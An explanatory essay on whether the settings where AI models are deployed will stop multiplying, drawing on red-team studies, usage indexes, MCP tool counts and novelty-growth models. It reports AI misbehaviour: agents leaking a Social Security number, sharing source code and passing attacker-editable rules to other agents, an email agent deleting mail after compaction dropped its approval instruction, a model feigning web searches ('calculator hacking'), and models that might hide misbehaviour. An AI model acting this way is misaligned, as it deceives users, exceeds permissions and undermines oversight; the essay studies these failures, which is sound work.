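# Will the range of settings where AI models are deployed stop expanding?

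## What counts as a new setting, and why the number matters

An AI model is a program that a developer trains and people then use in many settings, such as a chat window, a company's help desk, a web browser or a robot. Developers test a model before releasing it, but they find many of its failures only afterwards, when somebody uses it in a way the tests did not cover. Whether this cycle of finding and fixing failures can ever end depends partly on how many kinds of settings there are and whether new kinds keep appearing.

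OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) clearly sets out the cycle as deliberate policy. It describes AI progress as a series of gradually more useful systems, and holds that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Iterative discovery is a slightly broader term for finding failures through testing as well as use, fixing them, and repeating the process. After a model built for long runs misbehaved in ways its tests had missed, OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

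### Settings and failure classes

A setting, which some writers call a "deployment surface", is a kind of situation in which a model works. It includes the task, the tools the model can use, its permissions, its surroundings, how long it runs, and the people or other AI systems it deals with. If one of these changes in a way that matters, the setting is new, even if the task stays the same. The range of settings is all the distinct settings in which models are in real use at a given time.

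The phrase "in a way that matters" is hard to define. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) uses a concept very close to a setting, the "operational patch", which is a family of tasks together with its tools, workflows and evaluators over some stretch of time. A patch shifts when a change alters the list of failures that can occur in it. That rule is sensible for an engineer, but using it to count settings would make every new setting a source of new failures by definition, when whether new settings bring new failures is worth finding out. It is better to count settings by their circumstances and look separately at what goes wrong in them.

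Counting failures also requires a unit. Suppose an email assistant sends a price list to the wrong client and later an invoice to the wrong supplier, both times because it took the address from the most recent conversation. These are two incidents of one failure class, meaning a kind of unwanted behaviour with a common cause. Removing the cause prevents both incidents and all others like them, so the rate at which new classes appear matters more here than the rate at which new incidents do.

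Microsoft's team of in-house attackers keeps a list of failure classes for agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) recounts that the team published the list in April 2025 and added seven classes a year later. Some of the seven plainly result from new settings. One covers agents that operate a computer through its screen and so can pick up hostile instructions from what the screen displays. Another, "goal hijacking", looks more like a subdivision of an old class, since the earlier list included compromised agents but did not clearly separate out this pattern. The number of failure classes therefore depends partly on who defines them, and a longer list does not by itself prove that there are more causes.

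### One assistant in five settings

Take an assistant that handles the email of a sales manager. Its task never changes: deal with her correspondence.

At first the assistant only drafts replies. She reads and corrects each one before sending it, so if the assistant gets a date wrong or sounds rude, only she sees the mistake.

Then she lets the assistant send its replies itself. The replies might be the same word for word, with only a permission changed. But her reading was the safeguard, and without it, mistakes that used to take her ten seconds to fix now reach clients. The assistant also now decides who gets to see what. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report a case of this in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. One agent refused a direct request for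 a Social Security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email thread, it sent everything, including the number.

Next the assistant gets a memory, so it can recall that a certain client hates phone calls. Its setting now includes its own past, so what it writes today may depend on a message it read in March. A tester who gives it one email at a time will miss any failure that requires two emails in a particular order. A false note continues to cause harm after it is stored. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied kept their memory in files they could edit, which included their own operating instructions.

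After that the manager goes on holiday and leaves it running for a week. This changes the length of the run and the chance that anyone will notice trouble early. A long run can also produce more text than the model can hold in view, in which case the software condenses the record of its work, a step known as compaction. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported how compaction caused an email agent to fail for Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she approved. This worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox, she said in a comment quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, "was too huge and triggered compaction", and the compaction dropped her instruction. The agent began deleting her mail, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. The task and the instruction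 were the same in both inboxes, but the amount of mail was different, and few people would have thought to list that as a feature of the setting.

Finally, one of the manager's suppliers installs an assistant too, and the two programs start arranging deliveries with each other. The other party now replies within seconds, at any hour, and acts in the interest of a different company. Shapira and colleagues argue that contact between agents creates situations that don't arise with a single agent. In one of their cases, an agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. In another, an outsider got an agent to store a link to rules that the outsider could rewrite at will, and the agent passed the link to a second agent unprompted.

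These cases show that such failures happen, but they are weak evidence of how common the failures are, because the organisers encouraged the participants to cause trouble and most of what the agents did began with a human prompt.

### Why the unit is a model paired with a setting

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, gave what has become the standard argument that a developer cannot certify a model as safe without considering where it will be used. Their example is also email. A fraudulent message that urges somebody to click a link can read like an ordinary one. The harm lies in the linked page, which is never shown to the model that writes the message, so a model could refuse to write fraudulent emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse and thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents, but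 Yue's inbox suggests that it applies to accidents too. According to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), evaluators who leave the setting vague also risk attributing effects to the model that may come from the workflow, people's incentives, or how staff and software interact.

A new model can also misbehave in a setting that was well understood with the previous one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that keeps the situation fixed and changes only the model. It takes real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has a newer model write the next reply. The data, about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, contained one significant new kind of misbehaviour, called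 calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. It appeared with GPT-5.1 in ordinary chat, a very familiar setting.

Williams and colleagues looked again for new kinds of misbehavior with GPT-5.4 and found none. But calculator hacking, by then a known kind in a known setting, appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations, while the simulation had predicted fewer than 2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can probably fix. They also warn against applying their results to models that gain sharply different abilities to act, because the setting then changes along with the model.

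Each model needs testing in each setting, so the number of pairs to test is the number of models times the number of settings. A company that runs AI in 200 settings and adopts four new models a year has 800 new pairs each year, even if it never finds another use for AI. Much of the testing will carry over from one model to the next, though nobody can be sure beforehand which part. Once agents deal with other agents, a company also no longer controls its own settings. If the supplier upgrades its assistant, the sales manager's assistant is then working in a changed setting, even though nobody at her firm has changed anything.

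### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether the range of settings stops growing, whether it is finite, and whether we stop discovering new failures are three separate questions. People often confuse them, usually by wrongly inferring "there will always be new failures" from "there will always be new uses for AI", or "we will get to the end of this" from "there are only so many jobs in the world".

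The range of settings is saturated when new ones have stopped appearing or appear at a negligible rate. A steady total is not enough for saturation, since a hundred settings might fall out of use each year while a hundred unfamiliar ones replace them. Saturation describes what happens over time, so it is a different question from whether the range is finite, which concerns the settings that could ever exist. Whether further use and testing turn up almost no new failure classes is a third question, because the answer depends on the failures as well as on the settings.

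A finite range of settings can still be far too large to test exhaustively. If six features define a setting and each can take 20 values, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible settings. At a thousand a day, a tester would need about 175 years to try a single model in all of them. But if the same thirty causes of failure are shared by all 64 million settings, a few hundred well-chosen tests might find every cause.

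A range of settings that expands forever can still yield ever fewer new failures. If the *n*th new setting brings a new failure class with probability 1/*n*², the expected total over infinitely many settings is about 1.6, and discovery nearly stops after the first few. If the probability is instead 1/*n*, the expected total grows without limit, but slowly, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand settings and 14.4 after a million. Testers would expect to meet only about seven new classes between the thousandth setting and the millionth, so discovery would have stopped for practical purposes even though it would never be complete.

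Discovery can also continue after the range has stopped growing. Calculator hacking needed no new setting, only a new model.

Even if new classes stop appearing, the ones not yet seen could be severe. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of including it.

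### The case that discovery will finish, and the case that it will not

Most of the disagreement turns on whether failures in different settings come from a few shared causes or from many separate ones.

Those who expect discovery to finish, or nearly finish, think that the causes are few and that repairs carry over. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, comes close to this view in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The book argues that developers will get only one try at aligning a superhuman AI. Barak replies that they face a long sequence of problems and use the ones already met to handle the next, while they deploy models "in more and more settings". If they do this well, he thinks, they can drive a model's tendencies to resist correction and act covertly "down to zero". Jan Leike of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports something similar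 for one class of failure. He writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that simple changes to training brought "agentic misalignment" to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The argument also has a statistical version. *The Architecture of Errors* estimates that finding five more failure modes inside a fixed patch takes roughly 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more takes roughly 220 times as many. Neither Barak nor Leike promises success. Barak does not expect it by default, and Leike says that current methods rely on people being able to understand what the models do.

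The opposing case is that the list of causes can keep growing. Microsoft expects the range of possible failures to "continue to expand" as agents gain large-scale memory, start other agents on their own and act in the physical world. The tools that agents can use are already multiplying. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026) disputes the optimistic assumption that errors are finite and will all emerge in time. That assumption seems reasonable for a system with a fixed list of tasks, but the paper argues that practitioners have carried it over to systems without one. Repairs may also cause failures. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* hypothesises that a well-behaved system will generally go wrong after enough successive modifications, even when developers choose each one because it scores well on their safety measures. This does not always hold, according to the same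 piece, but where it does, developers would not finish discovering failures even if the range of settings never changed. A commenter under Barak's post suggests that sufficiently capable models might hide their misbehaviour, which would make the question harder to answer because developers would stop finding failures that were still there.

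## Two ways of counting settings, and why they disagree

Nobody counts settings directly, so researchers count proxies for them. The results of the two largest efforts seem to conflict on whether the range is still growing. Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations with Claude by the human task they most resemble, and its February 2026 sample contained hardly any tasks that were absent from earlier samples. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted the tools that developers publish for agents and found about 36 times as many in February 2026 as in January 2025. Both findings are probably right, since tasks and tools are different parts of a setting and one can change without the other.

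### Tasks on a fixed list

O*NET is a US government database that divides about a thousand occupations into nearly 19,000 tasks, such as correcting errors in software. Economists were using it to study automation before chatbots became common, so sorting AI use by O*NET task lets them compare that use with wages, education and employment.

Anthropic does this sorting in its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. Claude classifies the conversations, so staff don't have to read private ones. The full list of tasks is too long for a model to consider at once, so the model chooses in stages. Stein borrowed this method. In his version, the model first picks one of 12 broad categories, then one of about 33 clusters within it, then one of about 47 tasks within the cluster. It therefore considers about 92 options instead of 18,796.

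The March 2026 edition, *Learning curves*, compares a week in February with a week in November 2025. On Claude.ai, where people talk to Claude directly, use had spread out, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% of conversations to 19%. Use through the API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, had become more concentrated. Its top ten tasks made up 33% of traffic, up from 28% in August 2025, though nearly all of that rise came before November.

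The spread on Claude.ai came mostly from a change in the mix of old tasks rather than from new settings. Anthropic found that almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, and that far fewer tasks were novel than in the previous edition. Coding was moving from chat to the API. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Many casual users had also arrived, asking about sports, products and home maintenance.

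The share of jobs with at least a quarter of their tasks done on Claude barely moved from 49%. The January edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), reported that it had been 36% in earlier work. The share is cumulative, so a task counts permanently once it has appeared in any sample. This means the share can't fall, even if everybody stops using Claude for half of those tasks.

The count stalled well before the list was full. The November sample from Claude.ai contained a little over 3,000 tasks, about a sixth of the list. Much of the rest is physical work that nobody can do through a chat window. Some of it may also be hidden by a privacy filter, since Anthropic drops categories with very few conversations or users. New uses of AI nearly always start out rare, so the filter tends to remove them at first.

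The stall is still some evidence that people had found most of the desk work they would bring to a chatbot, but it isn't strong evidence, because it covers only three months and one company's products. In open-ended collections, the number of distinct kinds also usually grows more slowly than the number of observations (Heaps' law), so the rate of new tasks can fall even if the range never stops growing.

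### Tools that agents can use

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, counted tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. To let agents use a calendar, for example, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools such as "list events" and "create event". An agent's action space is the set of actions its tools let it take, so an agent that can only read a calendar can't cancel a meeting, even by mistake.

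Stein searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, then checked two popular lists for prominent servers he had missed. This produced 73,338 candidates. He removed duplicates and unpopular entries and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove those that were only documentation or unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model then classified each tool by the work it supports and by whether it reads information, reasons about it or acts on something. It also classified each server as narrow or general-purpose, where a general-purpose tool opens an unrestricted environment such as a web browser or a whole computer.

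To check the labels, Stein had 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning classify a hundred items each. Their labels matched the model's about three quarters of the time on the broad kind of work and 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts. They matched 72% of the time on whether a tool is general-purpose, but much of that could be chance. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on this question was only 0.3.

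The number of tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Stein also had download figures for 3,854 of the servers, whose monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million over the same period. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and general-purpose tools from 41% to 50%. These two trends are closely connected, because servers that can act made up 94% of general-purpose server downloads. People were increasingly giving agents a browser or a computer to operate instead of a single narrow function.

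Software work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the server downloads, a larger share than it has of chat. Most tools that take actions belong to occupations where mistakes have moderate consequences, such as systems administration. In medicine, Stein found tools for processing images but not for authorising prescriptions. Finance is the exception, with many more high-stakes tools than this pattern would predict. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase is close to the growth in tools overall, so payments don't seem to have grown unusually fast.

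Agents also help write the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for traces such as a commit that names Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author. A programmer who pastes code from a chat window leaves no such trace, so the true share is probably higher.

### The same tools on the other ruler

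Stein also sorted his tools by O*NET task, and all 177,436 of them fell under just 2,060 tasks, about 11% of the list, with an average of 86 tools per task. Taken alone, this result would suggest that agents are confined to a small part of human work. The same collection looks explosive when one counts tools instead, so the choice of unit accounts for much of the disagreement.

A closed list has a maximum, and each task found leaves fewer to find. A count based on such a list can also miss new things. The model that sorted Stein's tools had to choose the single best category for each, and all but two of the 177,436 ended up in one of the 12 broad categories. If a developer builds something with no human precedent, such as a tool that lets one agent hire another, the model will file it under the most similar human task, and the count of tasks will stay the same. This also weakens the argument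 that the range must level off because the list of human tasks is finite.

The larger problem is that a person can hand over far more of a task without changing which task it is. Anthropic acknowledges this in the January edition with the example of debugging, which could mean fixing one small error or reworking an entire body of code. API records make the problem worse because each one contains a single request and its reply, with no link to earlier requests, so an agent's night of work appears as many unconnected records. When Claude Code splits a coding job into small requests, the classifier labels them as separate tasks, and the traffic looks more varied than the work was.

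Anthropic measured the effect of delegation in the June 2026 edition, which was still the latest in mid-November. It had a model rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. About a third of the difference came from a different mix of outputs, and the rest from people delegating more of the same tasks. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt.

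The product seems to matter more than the model in explaining Claude Code's higher scores. Claude Code does use Anthropic's strongest class of model much more often (54% of sessions against 10%), and people may trust better models more. But among conversations that used the mid-range model, Sonnet, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher, although the people who choose Claude Code may also be more willing to delegate. The ratings are rough, and Anthropic has described measures of this kind as right about direction but not exact.

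O*NET classifies all these blog posts the same way, but they differ a lot in what can go wrong. Someone who goes through 13 rounds has a dozen chances to notice an invented quotation before the post is finished, while someone who types one prompt has to catch it at the end.

The sales manager's email assistant from the previous section shows what each count would miss. Its task never changed, so a count based on O*NET would record all five of its settings as one entry. A tool count would miss a bit less, since sending mail and storing memories may each need a tool. But running unattended for a week requires no new tool, and neither does dealing with the supplier's assistant, which can use ordinary email. The permission to send might not register either, because the server that reads her mail probably already offered a "send" tool that she had left switched off.

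### How much of the growth in tools is real

So the task count is too low. The tool count is too high, at least for now, because many published tools don't work and many others duplicate one another.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tested this by drawing 400 servers at random from a large part of the official MCP registry and trying to start each one once, without making repairs. Only 49% started and responded properly. Another 13% needed a password or key that he did not supply, and nearly all the rest failed. A few of those might have worked on a second attempt. An earlier survey of MCP directories, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), found that 8,656 of 17,630 entries, also about 49%, were valid. The others were abandoned, placeholders or otherwise unusable.

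Stein filtered his servers more strictly than a registry does, but he classified them from their descriptions without running them, so some of his tools surely don't work either. Broken tools affect the total more than the trend. If every tool in January 2025 worked and only half of those in February 2026 did, the number of working tools would still have grown 18-fold.

The evidence on duplicates is mixed. Afsar compared the descriptions of 2,766 tools from the servers that started and found that only 2.8% had a near-duplicate, always on the same server. But his method compares words, so two calendar tools described differently count as different tools. He also cites Kim and colleagues, who found widespread copying of the underlying code, and he can't rule out that people copy a server and rewrite its description. Even fifty independently written calendar tools would probably give an agent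 much the same setting.

Part of the 36-fold growth may also reflect AI making servers easier to write. When an agent can write a server in an afternoon, people will publish servers they wouldn't have spent a week writing. Downloads grew even faster, which suggests that demand was real, but they don't measure use directly. Stein's figures count installations, and an agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine for each run may reinstall the same server every time. He warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

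Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. In npm, the more concentrated of the two package collections, 13 of roughly 1,300 servers account for 79% of downloads. The shift from reading to acting could therefore be largely due to a few popular products, such as Microsoft's server for controlling a browser. The shift would still be important, but it would not mean that people were using tens of thousands of new tools.

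Software work is less dominant in other datasets. Stein compared his data with other studies and found that computing and mathematical work makes up 92% of tool downloads in his own data, 52% of Claude API use and only 30% of queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. People who install packages from npm tend to be programmers, so one would expect them to install programming tools. Collab365's *Anthropic says most Claude Cowork use is business work not coding* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that over 90% of Cowork use is not software development. The examples include reconciling spending and turning folders of contracts into lists of renewal dates.

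Tool counts can also be too low, as Cowork shows. An agent can use a browser to file a tax return, order shoes or answer a complaint, but the browser counts as only one tool. As general-purpose tools replace narrow ones, the number of tools could level off while the number of settings keeps growing. Stein recognises this problem. He also recognises that if agents start to write their own tools as needed, nobody will publish those tools and his method will stop working.

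The official registry was still growing after Stein's study ended. Afsar counted 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a gain of about 195 a day. These totals don't measure turnover, which can be high. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security scan of servers reachable over the internet, found that more than a third of the confirmed servers had disappeared between two runs within 72 hours. Servers can also change while keeping their names. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found 72,606 published versions of 21,643 servers in the registry, and no version's entry listed the tools that the server offered. An update could therefore change an agent's action space without the registry showing it.

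### What a better measure would record

*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) offers a third count that avoids some of these problems. It covers "skills", which are files of instructions that people write so that an agent can do a particular job repeatedly. A skill is better evidence of delegation than a chat, because writing one takes some commitment and the file shows what somebody wants done with a general-purpose tool. Lee and colleagues started with 3.8 million skill files from GitHub and had 887,568 left after removing files they could not retrieve, descriptions that were too short or not in English, duplicates, and anything unrelated to work.

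They then measured how close each skill was in meaning to about 18,000 O*NET tasks. The result resembles estimates of what AI can technically do more than records of what people do in chat, which supports the suspicion that chat data give a poor picture of agents. But the comparison still relies on a list of human tasks, and the filter discards skills that only describe how to set up an agent and involve no recognisable human job. If agents are creating new kinds of work, some of it was probably among the discarded skills.

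Other studies from 2026 measure how long agents run, which counts of tasks and tools don't measure. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex, the company's coding agent, running for 2.5 hours on one day in June. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work per day, which is possible only with several agents running at once, and that figure had grown by nearly 88% since early April. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six times as many hours as its employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

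AI companies are unusual workplaces, so these numbers are weak evidence about the average firm. But they show settings changing in ways that matter a lot for safety while the task and the tools stay the same. A programmer who watches one agent fix a bug will notice different failures from a programmer who leaves six agents fixing bugs overnight.

A better measure would record the whole setting for a sample of real runs, including details that both counts leave out, such as whether the agent could act without approval and whether it was working on a live system or a copy. The categories would have to be fairly coarse, because with much finer ones nearly every run would count as a new setting and the measure would be useless. Six features at four levels each, for example, give 4,096 possible settings, so a sample of a million runs would contain an average of 244 runs per setting.

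Any fixed grid of this kind is also a closed list, though, and would eventually fill up. Letting a computer find the categories doesn't entirely solve this. Stein also grouped his servers by similarity without using O*NET, but he tuned the method to produce between 40 and 60 groups, so the number of groups can't be used to tell whether the number of kinds was growing. A quarter of his data fitted no group, and that share is more interesting. Researchers could track it over time, add categories when parts of it cluster together, and re-sort the older samples whenever the list changes. They could then distinguish new settings from old ones that had only just been named.

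Some of what is needed already exists. Anthropic now classifies Claude Code sessions by the kind of work, who is doing it and whether it succeeds, and its June edition adds a label for what each conversation produces. The main obstacle is access to data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real use. In its pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies, and Anthropic ran the data collection for them. Even full access to one lab's records would give an incomplete picture of interactions between agents from different companies. If the sales manager's assistant runs on Claude and the supplier's runs on an OpenAI model, each lab has a record of only its own side.

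## How one new setting makes others possible

A setting combines several parts, such as tools and permissions, so the number of possible settings grows much faster than the number of parts. Suppose a company has 20 tools and gives each agent three of them. It can choose the three in 1,140 ways. If it also has four levels of permission (read, draft, act with approval, act alone), it has 4,560 possible settings. Varying how long the agent runs or whom it deals with would increase that number further.

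A 21st tool can join any of the 190 pairs of older tools, which adds 190 sets of three. At four settings per set, that makes 760 new settings, compared with 684 for the 20th tool. Because each new tool adds more settings than the one before, a company with 40 tools has 39,520 possible settings, nearly nine times as many as a company with 20.

Most of these combinations will never be used, because nobody needs an agent with, say, a weather forecast, a payroll system and a 3D printer. But if one in a hundred is useful, the number of useful combinations grows as fast as the number of useless ones. The bigger weakness of the argument is that a fixed set of tools gives a fixed number of combinations, so the range can keep expanding only if new tools keep appearing.

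### The adjacent possible

In 1996, the biologist Stuart Kauffman gave the name "adjacent possible" to molecules that do not exist yet but are "one reaction step away from the actual", a definition that Di Bona, Bellina and colleagues (2023) quote in *The dynamics of higher-order novelties*. He suggested that when one of these molecules forms, it brings others within reach that were previously two steps away. People have since applied the idea to technology, where it also explains why some inventions have to wait. For example, nobody could have built a video-sharing website when home connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second.

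The settings where AI is deployed seem to work this way too. The sales manager's assistant could not arrange deliveries with the supplier's assistant until both could send email without approval. Once thousands of assistants make such arrangements, somebody may want an agent that checks the agreements, or one that settles disputes over them, neither of which would have had anything to do before.

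Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, turned the theory of the adjacent possible into a formula. In its simplest version, if M things exist now, the number at the next step is

M(1 − μ) + α(2^M − M − 1)

The second bracket counts every combination of two or more existing things. α is the share of those combinations that somebody makes, and μ is the share of existing things that fall out of use. If people make every combination and nothing falls out of use, two things become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸. A smaller α delays this explosion but doesn't prevent it. Starting from two things, the count takes 85 steps to explode when α is 1 in 100, and 7,800 steps when α is 1 in 10,000. Losses don't stabilize the count either, because everything dies out above a critical rate of loss and the count still explodes below it.

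The number of AI settings will not follow this curve for long, because nobody can build 10³⁸ of them. The formula grows this fast because it assumes that people try a fixed share of all possible combinations, however many there are. Cortês and colleagues mention that a limited number of inventors could slow the growth, but they leave that version for later work. Weitzman (1998) had already put this limit at the centre of a theory of economic growth in *Recombinant Growth*, which modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones. His main conclusion was that growth ultimately depends less on the number of possible ideas than on people's capacity to develop them into something usable. If he is right, the range of AI settings will expand about as fast as people can try new ones, and agents that write their own tools should speed this up.

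### An urn that gains new colours

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) proposed a gentler model that is easier to compare with data. It uses an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour here stands for a kind of setting and each draw for one use of AI. Somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back with ρ more of the same colour, because known uses tend to attract imitators. If nobody has drawn that colour before, they also add ν + 1 balls of new colours, which stand for the settings that the novelty has brought within reach. One of these replaces the colour that has just stopped being new, so the stock of untried colours grows by ν.

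Say the urn starts with 10 balls of 10 colours, ρ is 4 and ν is 2. The first draw is bound to be new. Afterwards the urn contains 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 balls, of which 12 have untried colours, so the chance that the second draw is also new is 12 in 17, or 71%. More generally, if the urn started with N₀ balls, and t draws have shown D different colours, the chance that the next colour is new is

(N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt)

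Untried colours keep accumulating, but so do copies of familiar ones, and the long-run result depends on which accumulate faster.

When ν is smaller than ρ, imitation outweighs novelty, and the number of colours seen grows in proportion to t^(ν/ρ). In the example this is the square root of t, so a hundred times as many uses produce ten times as many kinds. The chance that a use is of a new kind falls about 32-fold between the thousandth use and the millionth. For AI, this would mean that new settings never stop appearing, but tests based on past use cover a growing share of what people do.

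When ν equals ρ, the number of colours grows as t divided by the logarithm of t. The chance of a novelty falls by only about half between the thousandth use and the millionth, so developers would be dealing with unfamiliar settings for as far ahead as they could plan.

When ν is larger than ρ, the share of draws that are new settles at a constant level. With ν at 6 and ρ at 4, that level is two in seven, or about 29%. A developer who had tested every setting anyone had ever used would still find 29% of the next month's use unfamiliar. Safety would then depend almost entirely on whether fixes made in old settings also worked in new ones.

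None of these cases levels off, because the model assumes that every novelty adds new colours to the urn, so it never runs out of them. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* describes an older urn, due to Hoppe, in which new colours also appear but one novelty doesn't help bring about another. There the number of colours grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, so going from a thousand draws to ten thousand adds about as many colours as going from ten thousand to a hundred thousand. If no new colours were added, the count would stop growing once every original colour had been drawn.

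Tria and colleagues therefore needed evidence that novelties trigger one another. They examined words in books, songs that people played online, edits to Wikipedia and tags on a bookmarking site. In all four, the number of kinds grew more slowly than the number of observations, as the urn with ν below ρ predicts. But this pattern alone doesn't establish triggering, because random draws from a fixed and suitably uneven collection can produce it too. So they also compared the records with shuffled copies. Related items, such as songs by the same writer, were closer together in the real records, as one would expect if one discovery leads to the next.

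This is reasonable evidence about how people explore, but weaker evidence about how the world expands, because most of these novelties were new only to one person. A band's second album already exists when a listener discovers it. Similarly, the range of settings where models are deployed grows only when someone uses a model in a setting where nobody has before. A firm that gives its first agent a browser doesn't expand that range, since thousands of other firms have already done the same.

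### Rarer novelties, but more of them

The pattern in those records is Heaps' law, which the information scientist H. S. Heaps described in 1978. It gives the number of distinct kinds, D, after n observations as

D = K·n^β

where K is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. In the urn with ν below ρ, β is ν/ρ. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) notes that this exponent stays the same even if new colours get a different number of copies from old ones.

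If K = 10 and β = 0.5, ten thousand uses show 1,000 kinds of setting and a million uses show 10,000. The chance that the next use is of a new kind falls from 5% to 0.5%. The Good–Turing method can estimate this chance from records of real use. The number of kinds depends heavily on the exponent β, which Tria and colleagues measured as 0.45 for words in books and 0.78 for the bookmarking tags. A hundredfold increase in use would multiply the number of kinds by 8 with the lower exponent and by 36 with the higher one. The exponent for AI settings is unknown.

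A falling chance per use is easy to mistake for a slowdown. Whether new kinds arrive more slowly also depends on how fast use is growing. If people use AI 10,000 times every month and the numbers above hold, the second month brings 414 new kinds and the hundredth brings 50. Now suppose instead that total use quadruples each year:

| | Total uses | Kinds seen so far | New kinds per month over the past year | Chance that the next use is new |
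|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 1,000 | – | 5% |
| After one year | 40,000 | 2,000 | 83 | 2.5% |
| After two years | 160,000 | 4,000 | 167 | 1.25% |
| After three years | 640,000 | 8,000 | 333 | 0.6% |

Each successive use is less likely to be of a new kind, yet new kinds arrive faster every year. If use grows exponentially, the monthly number of new kinds does too, at β times the growth rate. A developer who inspects a sample of the same size every month could therefore conclude that new kinds were arriving more slowly, even while users as a whole were producing more of them than ever. The monthly number of new kinds would fall once monthly use stopped growing.

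The count grows even faster when it includes combinations. Di Bona and colleagues measured how quickly new pairs and triples appear in listening histories, books and the titles of scientific papers, counting a pair as new the first time two items appear next to each other. The number of new pairs grew with a higher exponent than the number of new single items, and the exponent for new triples was higher still. Writers mostly produced new pairings of words they had already used rather than new words. The simple urn does not reproduce this, since its exponents for pairs and single items converge in the long run. Di Bona and colleagues therefore built a model in which the first use of a connection opens up further connections. For example, the first mobile phone with a camera made it obvious that a phone could also have a music player and satellite navigation.

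In one run of their model, the exponents were 0.56 for single items and 0.87 for pairs. At those values, a hundredfold increase in use multiplies the number of items by 13 and the number of pairs by 55. Listeners who discovered new songs at the same rate also differed widely in how fast they made new pairs, so one rate is a poor predictor of the other. This is another reason a count of tools could level off before the range of settings does.

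### Eighty years of new job titles

Human work provides a longer record than AI deployment of whether new kinds of work stop appearing. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 US census and as inventor of aeroplanes in the 1910 census. By 1950, enough people worked in the field for the Census Bureau to add "airplane designer" to its index of job titles.

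*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of this index and removed titles that only reworded older ones. It estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 held job titles added since 1940. The estimate is rough because the census does not report how many people hold each title. The paper assumed that if a tenth of the titles in an occupation were new, a tenth of its workers held them.

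Two years later the same economists obtained the job descriptions that workers had written on their survey forms. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. The older method would have put the figure at about one in three, so the 60% is probably too high as well. They also found that 7.2% of workers in 1950 had jobs introduced since 1930. Per decade, the two figures are almost the same. The comparison is rough because employment in a new job doesn't grow evenly, but it suggests that new kinds of work kept appearing at a fairly steady rate.

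Many of the new titles are specialisations, such as "solar photovoltaic electrician", and some are old jobs that had become common enough to list, such as sommelier, which the index added in 2010. The solar trade might involve little that was new to an AI system that already worked well for electricians.

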